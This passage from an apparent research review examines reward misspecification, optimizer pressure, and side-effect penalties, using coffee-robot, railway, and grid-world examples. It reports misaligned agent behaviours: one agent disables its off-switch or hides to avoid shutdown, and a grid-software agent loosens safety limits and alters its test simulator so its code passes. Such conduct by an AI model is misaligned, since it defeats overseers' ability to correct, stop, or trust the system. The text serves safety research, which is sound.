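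| None | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| Average higher by 0.5 | 41.4% | 20.4% |
| Spread 20% wider | 54.0% | 33.7% |
| Both | 86.8% | 50.1% |

For the normal returns, an advantage of 0.5 is modest, at half a standard deviation. With both advantages, the odds of an unethical choice are about 59 times what they would be at random. The first row corresponds to side effects that don't help the agent, and searching harder doesn't make those more likely.

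A modest advantage matters so much because the AI chooses from the extreme top of the range. Measure scores in standard deviations above the ordinary average. With normal returns, a strategy whose average is 0.5 higher is about three times as likely as an ordinary one to score above 2, about seven times as likely to score above 4, and about 19 times as likely to score above 6. The more strategies the AI compares, the higher the winning score. So even if only a small, fixed share of strategies is unethical, the chance of choosing one approaches certainty as the number of strategies grows.

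The exception is when returns are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far less rare than in a normal distribution. (This is a different idea from the long tail of rare kinds.) In a Pareto distribution, for example, the chance of a return above *x* is *x*^(−ν), where a smaller ν means a fatter tail. The best returns are then so large that a fixed advantage of 0.5 hardly matters. A wider spread still helps, but it multiplies the chance of beating any high score by the same factor, (1 + γ)^ν, where γ is the extra spread. However many strategies the AI compares, the chance of an unethical choice levels off at

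*p* = η(1 + γ)^ν / [1 − η + η(1 + γ)^ν]

With 10% unethical strategies and a 20% wider spread, this is about 16% when ν is 3 and about 50% when ν is 12. Fat tails therefore limit the effect of the search, but they don't necessarily make it small.

The calculation assumes that the strategies' returns are independent. Real strategies are often similar, so 10,000 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. Beale and colleagues suggest estimating that smaller number. The result also depends on having scores that distinguish bad strategies from good ones, which a pass-or-fail verdict like AppWorld's may not do.

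An auditor can use the same effect to find bad plans by checking the highest-scoring ones first. In the simulation with normal returns and both advantages, 38.6% of the 200 highest-scoring strategies were unethical, compared with 10% of all strategies. Even that sample understates the risk, because the strategy the AI chose was unethical 86.8% of the time.

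## How exact would an objective have to be to be safe?

The coffee robot's owner would wait 60 seconds to keep her vase, but any weight above two on the vase is enough to make the robot take the detour. The range of safe weights shrinks when the robot has more options. Suppose the detour breaks the vase one time in ten, and a slower detour takes 20 seconds and never breaks it. By the owner's objective, the direct route scores −70, the detour −18 and the slow detour −20. The robot now picks the detour, her best option, only if the designer's weight is between about 2.2 and 80. With a weight of 100 it takes the slow detour, which is worse for her by the equivalent of two seconds, and with a weight of 1 it takes the direct route, which is worse by 52.

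An objective can be inexact and still be safe, but some errors do far more harm than others. Some researchers calculate how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. Others assume that the objective is right in some respect, such as naming every variable, and work out how bad the result can still be.

### A minimum number of bits

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* derives a lower limit on the information an objective must contain to be safe. The limit covers objectives that score only outcomes, which the paper calls consequentialist, not those that score the agent's actions directly.

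Its main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The designers reward the agent for few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a blackout. The designers could forbid either change once they knew about it, but the theorem concerns how much they would have to specify beforehand.

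In the model, every outcome has a true value between −1 and 1. The designer first fixes the objective. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and carries out the plan with the highest expected score.

An agent that knows neither what people want nor how the world works is mostly harmless in this model. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network just falls over. A very capable agent that optimizes an arbitrary objective is much more dangerous, because it rearranges the world for a goal that has nothing to do with people. The relevant cases are those where the arbitrary objective leads to a value near zero and the harmless robot leads to a much higher one. The safety threshold lies between these two values, and any performance below it counts as catastrophic.

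Theorem 1 gives the minimum number of bits of information about people's preferences that an objective must contain if the agent is to reach the threshold on average:

(1/*s*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))]

- *v* is the safety threshold.
- *q* is the average true value that results from optimizing an uninformed objective, plus half the standard deviation of that value.
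- *s* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments that might turn out to be the real one.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The expression in square brackets is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is roughly the information needed to raise the chance of a good outcome from *q* to *v*.

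A toy case in the paper shows why the formula then divides by *s*. Each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the objective ranks all the outcomes. Every outcome gets a random label from 1 to *L*, and then one label is drawn. Only outcomes with that label are attainable, so the agent picks the highest-ranked of them. Because the designer writes the ranking before the draw, the top outcome under every label has to be reasonably likely to be safe. The ranking therefore needs a fallback for each case in which the better choices turn out to be impossible. Information about one label's outcomes doesn't help with another's, so the designer needs *L* times as much information as for a single label.

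### Is that a lot of information?

If the threshold is 0.5 and *q* is 0.01, the expression in square brackets equals 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by an attainability of one in a million gives about 2.33 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many phone photos.

A designer could supply the information by repeatedly saying which of two outcomes is better. Each answer carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.33 million answers. At ten seconds each, a hundred people could give them in under two working weeks. The theorem sets only a minimum, so 290 kilobytes may not be enough, but with these numbers it doesn't show that a safe objective is out of reach.

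| *q* | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | one in a million | 21 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supposes that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify. For the grid agent, an outcome is the whole record of future requests, data and test logs. If a contingency plan needs millions or billions of such records, the designer would have to supply millions or billions of terabytes, which is prohibitive.

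This supposition is mistaken because the length of a record does not determine how hard it is to find a safe one. Suppose every record is a terabyte long and one in a hundred is safe. If the designer and the agent share a numbered list of records in random order, the designer can identify a safe one by giving its number, which would be around 100 and take about seven bits. The term in square brackets in the theorem depends on how rare safe outcomes are. For it to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, *q* would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

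Safe records may well be that rare among all possible terabyte records, since nearly all of those are random noise. But *q* describes the futures that a capable agent would bring about with an arbitrary objective, and the paper's example doesn't show that good futures are as rare among these.

Low attainability can more easily make the minimum enormous. Suppose a record includes 100 coin tosses that the agent can't influence. No exact record then has a better chance than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and with *q* at 0.01 the minimum rises to about 3 × 10³⁰ bits, far more than all the world's computers can store. The number is this large only because the theorem treats the value of each record as independent of every other, even though nobody cares how the coins land.

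### Outcomes that resemble one another

If the value of each outcome were independent of the others, learning that one future with an intact vase is good would reveal nothing about the same future with the hall lamp on. An objective built from variables couldn't work in such a world, because knowing that the vase is intact wouldn't help predict an outcome's value. Human preferences are more regular than that, so a few weights are sometimes enough to score a billion combinations.

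Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, while the values of different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same except that *s* is now the chance of reaching some outcome in the most attainable group. Records that differ only in the coin tosses can go into one group, and the tosses then add nothing to the minimum.

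*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* nevertheless argues that grouping is unlikely to help the designer, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. In an environment without chance, if every outcome in a group is attainable in the same circumstances, the group is no more attainable than any one of its members, so the minimum doesn't fall.

At the opposite extreme, whether one member of a group is attainable doesn't depend on whether the others are. Suppose a group has a million members, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Then the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to less than four.

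Real cases lie somewhere in between. A storm that brings down a town's only power line rules out every future in which the town has grid power that evening. But an agent that wants to keep a hospital's lights on can usually find a way, such as using a generator if the grid is down. The more substitutes people would accept, the less information the objective needs. Neither theorem settles how much people would accept, since that depends on their preferences, and the paper leaves more realistic kinds of resemblance to future work.

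Scoring only outcomes also matters. A rule about actions, such as "stay in your dock", takes very few bits. An objective over outcomes can reward futures where the robot is in its dock, but in some of those futures the rest of the house has burned down.

### Right about almost everything

Counting bits doesn't show which errors are dangerous. Cross and colleagues consider researchers who compare an agent's objective with people's values and deploy the agent if the two are close enough. They call an objective catastrophic if every sufficiently powerful optimizer that pursues it drives the expected true value towards the value of the worst possible state.

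In one railway example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People score the state in which both trains go straight at 0.9, the two states in which only one train turns at 0.7 and 0.4, and the state in which both turn and crash at 0. An objective could match the first three scores exactly but give the crash a 1. A strong optimizer would then crash the trains.

Theorem 4.1 generalizes this to any finite world in which people give no state a perfect score of 1. A catastrophic objective can then pass any test that allows an error in even one state. With 30 switches instead of two, there are about a billion states, and the test would have to reject an objective that is wrong in just one of them.

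The standard is looser when people regard some states as perfect. No score exceeds 1, so a terrible state can at most tie with a perfect state that is scored correctly. A catastrophic objective must therefore underrate every perfect state as well as overrate a terrible one. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, it must give the wrong score to at least 101 states. This offers limited protection, because an agent could still choose a crash that ties with a perfect state, even though the definition doesn't count that objective as catastrophic.

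Theorem 5.1 covers worlds that vary continuously. The test now allows a small difference in score everywhere and a larger one on a small fraction of states. However strict the test, some catastrophic objective passes it. To build one, start with people's own values and add a spike at the worst state, narrow enough that the test almost never samples it. (The full proof also needs a narrow dip elsewhere and slightly flattened extremes.)

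A weak optimizer may never find the spike. Suppose a tenth of possible states are good and score 0.9, while a millionth are worthless but score 1 and form the spike. At power 50, a Boltzmann optimizer is about 670 times as likely to end up in a good state as in the spike. The odds are about even at power 115, and at power 200 the spike is nearly 5,000 times as likely. Good results from a weaker agent would be poor evidence about a stronger one with the same objective.

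The theorems prove only that bad objectives exist. Cross and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that training is likely to produce one, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. It would be odd for training to create a spike at exactly the worst state. To calculate the probability of a bad objective, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible objective. Training seems more likely to produce simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so simplicity alone doesn't determine these probabilities.

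The results show that a proxy's agreement with the intended objective on a random sample of states can't guarantee safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressure it will be under in use. At the railway junction, checking just the highest-scoring state would have revealed the crash.

### Would naming every variable be enough?

Even a designer who managed to list every variable would still have to decide how to combine them. Neth criticizes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for covering only what he calls subset proxies, which drop some variables and keep the rest. A proxy can also include all the right variables but combine them too simply. For example, if people's true objective is a weighted sum and nobody knows the weights, a designer might just add the variables up.

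Cross and colleagues study such cases, which they call "tradeoff proxies". A tradeoff proxy depends on every variable people care about and rises whenever one of them rises and the others stay the same. It can differ from people's preferences only in how much of one variable it trades for a given amount of another.

An optimizer with such a proxy ends up on the frontier, because anywhere else it could raise one variable without lowering the others. Theorem 6.1 applies to worlds where the possible states are bounded. It includes the earlier result that, for any frontier state people value little, some tradeoff proxy leads there. It also establishes that no tradeoff proxy reliably leads to a value below that of the worst frontier state.

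To prove that a bad frontier state leads to a bad proxy, Cross and colleagues draw a surface that touches the set of possible states only at that point. With two variables, the surface is a curve that always slopes downward. They then construct a proxy that gives every point on the curve the same score and every point beyond it a higher score. Since no possible state lies beyond the curve, the bad state gets the highest score.

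In the restaurant example, naming every variable doesn't even improve the worst case, because an agent whose objective left out satisfaction would also give it up entirely to serve more meals.

The worst result on the frontier can be the worst result overall if the possible states form a tilted diamond, with people's favourite state at one end and their least favourite at the other. Cross and colleagues regard such shapes as unnatural, along with shapes that allow no bad tradeoff proxies at all. For example, if two variables could each reach their maximum without affecting the other, every tradeoff proxy would lead to the same ideal state.

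### What wrong weights cost

Suppose people care about two variables, *a* and *b*. Neither can be negative, and their squares can add up to at most 1. People value 2*a* + *b*, but the agent maximizes *a* + 2*b*, which reverses the weights. The best outcome for people is about *a* = 0.89 and *b* = 0.45, which is worth 2.24 to them. The agent instead chooses about *a* = 0.45 and *b* = 0.89, which is still worth 1.79 to them, or 80% of the maximum.

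| Agent's weights on *a* and *b* | *a* | *b* | Share of achievable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (correct) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 100% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 95% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 80% |
| 1 and 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 53% |
| almost 0 and 1 | almost 0 | 1.00 | 45% |

With the simple sum that Neth describes, an agent keeps 95% here. An agent that almost ignores *a* keeps only 45%, almost the same as if its objective left *a* out.

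Adding variables doesn't necessarily make rough weights more harmful. Suppose people value 100 variables equally, and the variables' squares again add up to at most 1. If the agent's weights are all between 1 and 2, it achieves at least 94% of the maximum value, and the same is true with a million variables. If it puts nearly all its weight on one of the 100, it achieves only about 10%. A designer who can list the variables and guess each weight to within a factor of two could do quite well in this case.

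Small errors in the objective cause only small losses here because the limit is curved. If *a* and *b* share a fixed budget instead, so that their sum is at most 1, the best plan is at a corner again, and an agent that puts even slightly more weight on *b* keeps only half the achievable value. The small losses also assume that people's real values are a sum. Under that assumption, with 100 equal variables and a curved limit, leaving one out loses only half a percent of the achievable value, but the real loss would be far larger if the missing variable were breathable air.

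### Overrating and underrating

If the coffee robot's objective scored the direct route at −1,000 instead of −70, the robot would behave exactly as its owner wants. Errors in that direction are often harmless. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a general limit on the loss from optimizing a proxy:

loss ≤ (true value of the best option − highest proxy score) + largest overestimate of any option

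In the original case with two routes, the detour is the best option, with a true value of −12. The direct route has the highest proxy score, −10, so the bracket is −2. The proxy overestimates the direct route by 60 because it leaves out the vase. The limit is therefore 58, which is exactly what the owner loses when she gets −70 instead of −12.

An objective can be far too harsh on most options and still be safe, provided that it scores at least one good option fairly. A large overestimate of any option is dangerous, because the optimizer will find it. Omitting a variable tends to cause overestimates, because the objective doesn't penalize damage to that variable. A designer who is unsure about an outcome can score it low to be safe, but only if they have thought of it.

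The way an agent learns adds a further requirement. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines policy-gradient training, which adjusts a model step by step to raise its expected reward. Suppose a model's outputs initially score 0.2 on average. The best output scores 1, and a bad output scores 0.5 but is initially more likely than the best one. Training may then stall near the bad output, because that output scores above the average. The objective ranks the best output first, so a perfect optimizer would choose it, but a model still in training may produce the bad output for a long time.

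### When is a loss a catastrophe?

If safety required complete agreement, nearly every objective would fail. Skalse and others (2022) call an objective hackable if it ranks one way of behaving strictly above another that is strictly better for people. According to Cross and colleagues' summary, they found that essentially no two different objectives avoid this. For example, if *a* and *b* both start at 0.5, moving 0.1 from *a* to *b* raises *a* + 2*b* by 0.1 and lowers 2*a* + *b* by 0.1. Some such move exists unless the agent's weights on *a* and *b* are in exactly the right proportion. By this standard, the agent that kept 95% of the value fails along with the one that kept 45%.

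Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition has a different defect. Neth points out that it rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although optimizing a proxy can surely do harm even when things can only get so bad. In his example, people care about the sum of happiness and beauty. An agent that pursues only happiness leaves the sum at 4.25, when 6.64 was possible. Neth then squeezes utility into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. The ranking of states and the agent's behaviour stay the same, but the condition no longer holds. The loss also looks much smaller, since utility falls only from about 0.999 to 0.986, so a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine how serious a loss is.

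Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two reference points. Baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does worse than this is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, like a robot that knocks over a vase. Orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. It is usually far below the baseline, because people have long been improving the world to suit themselves and have evolved to like some of what was already there, such as oxygen.

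They illustrate orthogonal value with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. Suppose players have built a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 types of block. Filling every cell at random would almost certainly leave no buildings or parks. The orthogonal course of events comes from the probability distribution with the shortest computer program, among those that are independent of people's preferences. That program is too short to describe a park or anything people would especially hate, so orthogonal value is still much higher than the value of what a malicious agent would cause.

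Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it is no better than η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value). At degree 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. In Marklund and colleagues' small grid world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

The new definition also affects the minimum number of bits. The *q* in Theorem 1 depends on what a capable agent would achieve with an arbitrary objective. Marklund and colleagues used this as a reference point in an early version of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, but now call it problematic because it relies on non-obvious facts about the environment. The theorem's inequality remains valid, but it is less clear that its threshold separates catastrophes from lesser harms.

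Whether the same wrong weights are a disaster or an improvement on this scale depends on the starting values of *a* and *b*. Suppose both are 0.6 before deployment, which is worth 1.8 to people, and that orthogonal value is 0. The agent with swapped weights achieves 1.79, so it does almost no harm. The agent that almost ignores *a* achieves about 1, which is catastrophic to degree 0.44. But if *a* and *b* had both started at 0.3, which is worth 0.9, even that agent would leave people slightly better off.

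## Can one general rule protect everything left unnamed?

The coffee robot's designers could try telling it to deliver coffee quickly and leave everything else as it was. That rule would cover the vase, the painting behind the sofa, the neighbour's cat and anything else nobody listed. If the robot can follow the rule, its designers don't need a complete list.

### Holding everything else fixed

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a rule to leave every unnamed variable unchanged works perfectly if the robot can obey it. The designer's proxy is human utility *U* with each unnamed variable fixed at its starting value. By Proposition 2, the proxy equals *U* in any state where the unnamed variables still have those values, which follows from substituting the values into *U*. While the robot obeys the rule, every gain in the proxy is therefore an equal gain in human utility, however hard the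 robot optimizes.

In the recommender example, a system that started at (1, 1, 3, 3) and maximized revenue plus quality drove diversity and well-being to zero and raised utility from 8 to 14.14. If it has to hold those two at 3, it can raise revenue and quality to about 6.4 each, for a utility of 18.8. But the rule also blocks good trades. From (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being take up 98 units of the 100-unit budget and revenue and quality use the other two, so the system can't improve anything, although a utility of 20 was possible.

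Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes". Researchers have tried to approximate a rule against such effects by discouraging change to the world as a whole.

### Two ways to measure impact

An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward according to how far the world has moved from some reference state, called the baseline:

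reward − β × *d*(current state; baseline state)

The designer has to choose the baseline, the measure of deviation *d* and the weight β. (This baseline is a state to compare the world with. Marklund and colleagues' baseline value is a standard for judging how well the agent has done.)

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) prefer a penalty to a ban on irreversible changes. A ban would stop a robot from needlessly breaking a vase as it crosses a room, but it would also stop the robot from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A penalty can be larger than the reward for crossing the room two seconds faster by breaking the vase, but smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

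Their measure, relative reachability, is based on what the agent has made impossible:

1. The reachability *R*(*x*; *y*) of state *y* from state *x* is the expected value of γᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs if it heads for *y* as well as it can. The discount factor γ is at most 1. At exactly 1, *R* is the probability of ever getting there.
2. For each state *s*, take the reachability of *s* from the baseline and subtract its reachability from the current state. Count a negative result as zero.
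3. Average the results over all states.

As a formula, with |*S*| for the number of states:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0)

Suppose the coffee robot is in the kitchen or at the sofa, the lamp is on or off, and the vase is whole or broken, which makes eight possible states. Let γ be 1. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all eight states, since it could always break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only four, so *d* is 4/8, or 0.5. The detour keeps all eight reachable and adds no penalty. The direct route now scores −10 − 0.5β and the detour −12, so the robot takes the detour for any β above 4, even though the reward still has no term for the vase.

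A simpler measure would be how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues reject it because it reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so a robot gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The relative reachability penalty rises with each broken vase, but by less each time. In a room with a hundred vases, each break halves the number of reachable states. The first break adds 0.5 to the penalty and the second adds 0.25. After the first ten, the other ninety together add less than 0.001.

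Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalize the idea in a method they call attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which serve only to measure impact. For auxiliary reward *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the total the agent could still collect if it took action *a* now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The agent maximizes

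reward − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(nothing)

where "nothing" means not acting and λ is the weight. Suppose the coffee robot has auxiliary rewards for flowers in the vase, a lit lamp and a clean floor, and could collect 10 points on each if it did nothing. Breaking the vase reduces the first to zero. If the robot can still sweep up the pieces and light the lamp, the other two stay at 10. The change is 10 out of 30, so the direct route scores −10 − λ/3. Any λ above 6 makes the robot take the detour, provided that the detour leaves all three totals alone.

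Because of the vertical bars, the penalty also applies when the agent becomes more capable. Turner and colleagues chose this with shutdown in mind. Suppose people would switch the agent off if it did nothing. By hiding, it would keep abilities that it would otherwise lose, and a penalty on decreases alone would not apply.

Changes that the agent can easily undo have little effect on the total reward it can attain. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* proves a bound on this effect for rewards between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the agent receives no reward while it undoes the change and is then as well off as before. With a discount factor of 0.97 and a change that takes two steps to make and two to undo, the attainable total shifts by at most 6% of its maximum.

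### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, gives the agent a reason to prevent changes caused by other people and natural processes. If the coffee robot's owner eats a biscuit, no action can restore the starting state, so the robot has a reason to take the biscuit away before she eats it. Krakovna and colleagues call this "interference".

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The owner would have eaten the biscuit anyway, so the robot is no longer penalized for it. The robot is still penalized for the coffee on the table for as long as it is there, because there would be no coffee if the robot had never acted. Once it has collected its reward for the delivery, it can reduce the penalty by carrying the cup back to the kitchen and pouring the coffee out, which is called offsetting. In Krakovna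 and colleagues' example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back on the belt to break.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing at that step only. It receives the penalty for the delivery once, and undoing the delivery doesn't cancel that penalty.

The agent's penalty also doesn't shrink if it prevents the damage its own action would cause. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door. They concluded in 2021 that no existing baseline allowed this kind of offsetting while preventing the harmful kind. Another proposal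 was to permit all offsetting but keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

Delayed harm is a further difficulty. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so the designers have to project both options forward, usually by assuming that the agent does nothing from then on. If a robot jumps, this projection leaves out anything the robot would do to prepare for landing.

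Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. If an agent driving on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. Spilling coffee on the seats makes nothing worse than the crash would, so the agent isn't penalized for it. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but someone would have to define the equivalent for every task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction as its baseline.

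### Tests in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in three small grid worlds. In the first, a sushi dish moves along a belt towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal whether or not it takes the dish off. In the second, the vase is on the belt. In the third, a box blocks the agent's way, and taking the shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner. The table gives the results for relative reachability with a discount factor of 0.99. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as the designers wanted, and 0 means it behaved as they feared.

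| World | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase on belt | 0.98 | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

In the first two worlds, the agent did well without any penalty, so those worlds mainly tested whether a penalty causes new problems. Only the world with the box tested whether a penalty prevents damage. The researchers also tuned β separately for each penalty and world, keeping the value that scored best on the designers' true preferences. The agent never saw that score, but the researchers needed it to choose β, and designers who could write it down for a real agent could use it as the objective.

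Turner and colleagues used five grid worlds, including versions of the box and the vase on the belt. Attainable utility preservation passed all five. Relative reachability, with the inaction baseline and a penalty only on decreases, passed three, and an agent without a penalty passed two. Changing one design choice at a time showed which mattered:

- With the starting state as the baseline, the agent interfered with a moving pallet.
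- With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt.
- With a penalty only on decreases, it disabled its off-switch.

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used their design choices. The improvement therefore seems to come more from the baseline and the penalty on increases than from the auxiliary rewards.

These worlds are tiny. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test, a game that extends Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Agents trained without a penalty earned good rewards but tended to cause large side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* then tried attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary reward, produced by a neural network trained to compress views of the game into one number. It measured side effects as disturbance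 to patterns of green cells, compared with how they would have developed without the agent. The agent's reward did not depend on these cells.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, easy version | 28% | slightly higher |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Build grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
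| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A cruder penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its starting value, reduced side effects even further in the second and fourth tasks, but the agent earned less reward. In the third task, where cells change by themselves, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

These are good results for a method that gave the agent no information about green cells. But the agents were tested on the same levels they trained on, and in a separate experiment side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The agent stopped moving at high values of λ.

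### Penalties for language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating a finished agent. Some work from 2026 penalizes side effects, but mainly harms that the researchers named beforehand.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents working for different teams ask one another for favours, some of which damage the work of a team that isn't present. Among favours designed as traps, a penalty for that damage reduced the rate of damage from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the agents that asked succeeded less often by the same amount, so the penalty made agents safer partly by making them less helpful. An automatic report of downstream errors seemed to help agents carry out favours more safely while still granting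 them.

In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained with a penalty and no reward for finishing the task ended every run with a success rate of zero, because doing nothing avoids every penalty. The paper recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main signal and also rewarding the agent for meeting the requirements behind the penalty.

Overman and Bayati (2026) come closer to a general rule in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from several evaluators, such as smaller models, and penalize an action if its scores differ from those of a cautious default. Their system raises the penalty's weight after each failure and lowers it after each success, so someone still has to define failure.

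### Which changes count?

The coffee robot's penalty worked because the description of its world left out the dust under the sofa. Suppose the designers add a fourth feature, whether the dust is undisturbed, and the detour permanently disturbs it. There are now 16 states. If the robot takes the direct route, it breaks the vase and can no longer reach the eight states with a whole vase. If it takes the detour, it can no longer reach the eight states with undisturbed dust. Both routes have a penalty of 0.5, so the robot takes the faster one and breaks the vase, whatever the value of β.

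Leaving the dust out of the description of the world solves this, but only because the designers know that nobody cares about dust. If they also leave out every feature that describes the cat, the agent can step on its tail without changing the state, so the penalty is zero. An impact penalty can protect a variable that the reward omits only if the description of the world includes it.

Describing the world in more detail doesn't help, because almost any action then counts as a large change. Lindner and colleagues point out that this gets worse as agents get better at predicting consequences. An agent that foresees every disturbed air current will face a large penalty for any action. If the penalty weight β is high, the agent does nothing, but a β low enough to let it work also allows real damage. A coarser description would help, but an advanced system might develop its own features, and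 the designers would then lose control over their level of detail.

Even when a penalty measures the right features, the size of a change doesn't show how harmful it is. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction gives off a kilogram of poison per batch and an equally productive one gives off three kilograms of oxygen. The system chooses the poison for any penalty weight β above zero, unless β is so high that the system shuts the plant down. A general penalty also discourages improvements, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air for free.

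The measure can tell poison from oxygen only if it includes how much people mind each change. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* penalizes only negative effects, which it identifies by estimating the value of states in imagined situations. Attainable utility preservation can do something similar if the designer picks auxiliary rewards that reflect what people care about. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states far more than others. They suggest adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, to their average, but designers who do this are again writing down values.

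### How much does a rough measure need to know?

The best reply is that a rough measure of impact needs far less information than a full objective. In Turner and colleagues' box world, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the damage, even though they carried no information about boxes.

The eight-state kitchen shows how this can work even if nobody knows that the vase matters. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives each state a random score, and the robot could eventually reach the best state and stay there. The vase is whole in half of the states, so there is a 50% chance that the best state is one of them. If it is, breaking the vase lowers the score the robot can attain. With five such rewards, the chance that the break lowers the attainable score for at least one of them is 1 − 1/2⁵, or about 97%.

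But the same five rewards would register disturbed dust just as reliably, because they detect lost options regardless of their value. Lost options are still a useful warning, because people arrange their homes to suit themselves, so most large, irreversible changes there are bad. The arrangement of a home therefore reflects preferences that the designers don't have to write down. The warning is much less useful in a burning house, where the right action changes a great deal.

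Measuring lost options also misses some harms, because it counts only the agent's own options. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* warns that an agent may affect distant parts of the world without changing what it can attain. For example, if a robot that can never leave the house pours paint down the drain, any damage outside doesn't reduce the robot's options.

The designers still have to choose β, but the range that works can be wide. Suppose the coffee robot can also make an omelette, which is worth 40 seconds to its owner. Whether the eggs are broken is another two-valued feature, so breaking them also adds a penalty of 0.5β. The robot spares the vase if β is above 4 and makes the omelette if β is below 80. A designer could aim for 18, miss by a factor of four in either direction, and still get both results.

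The range depends on how much the agent gains from the harmful change. If the detour took 60 seconds instead of 12, breaking the vase would save 50 seconds. The owner would still rather keep the vase, which is worth 60 seconds to her, but the robot now spares it only if β is above 100. At that level it won't make omelettes, so no value of β gives the owner what she wants in both cases. In general, one weight is enough only if every harmful change gains the agent less, per unit of penalty, than every worthwhile change does. This condition gets harder to meet as the agent becomes more capable, because it finds shortcuts that gain it more.

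Designers may not discover the problem in time by tuning the penalty weight. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, which seemed to work in their box world. Lindner and colleagues reply that a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps can go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. In the omelette case, no weight between those two is safe. The designers could fix this by valuing whole vases more than whole eggs, but only if they had thought of vases.

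## Is a partial list enough if it is revised as problems appear?

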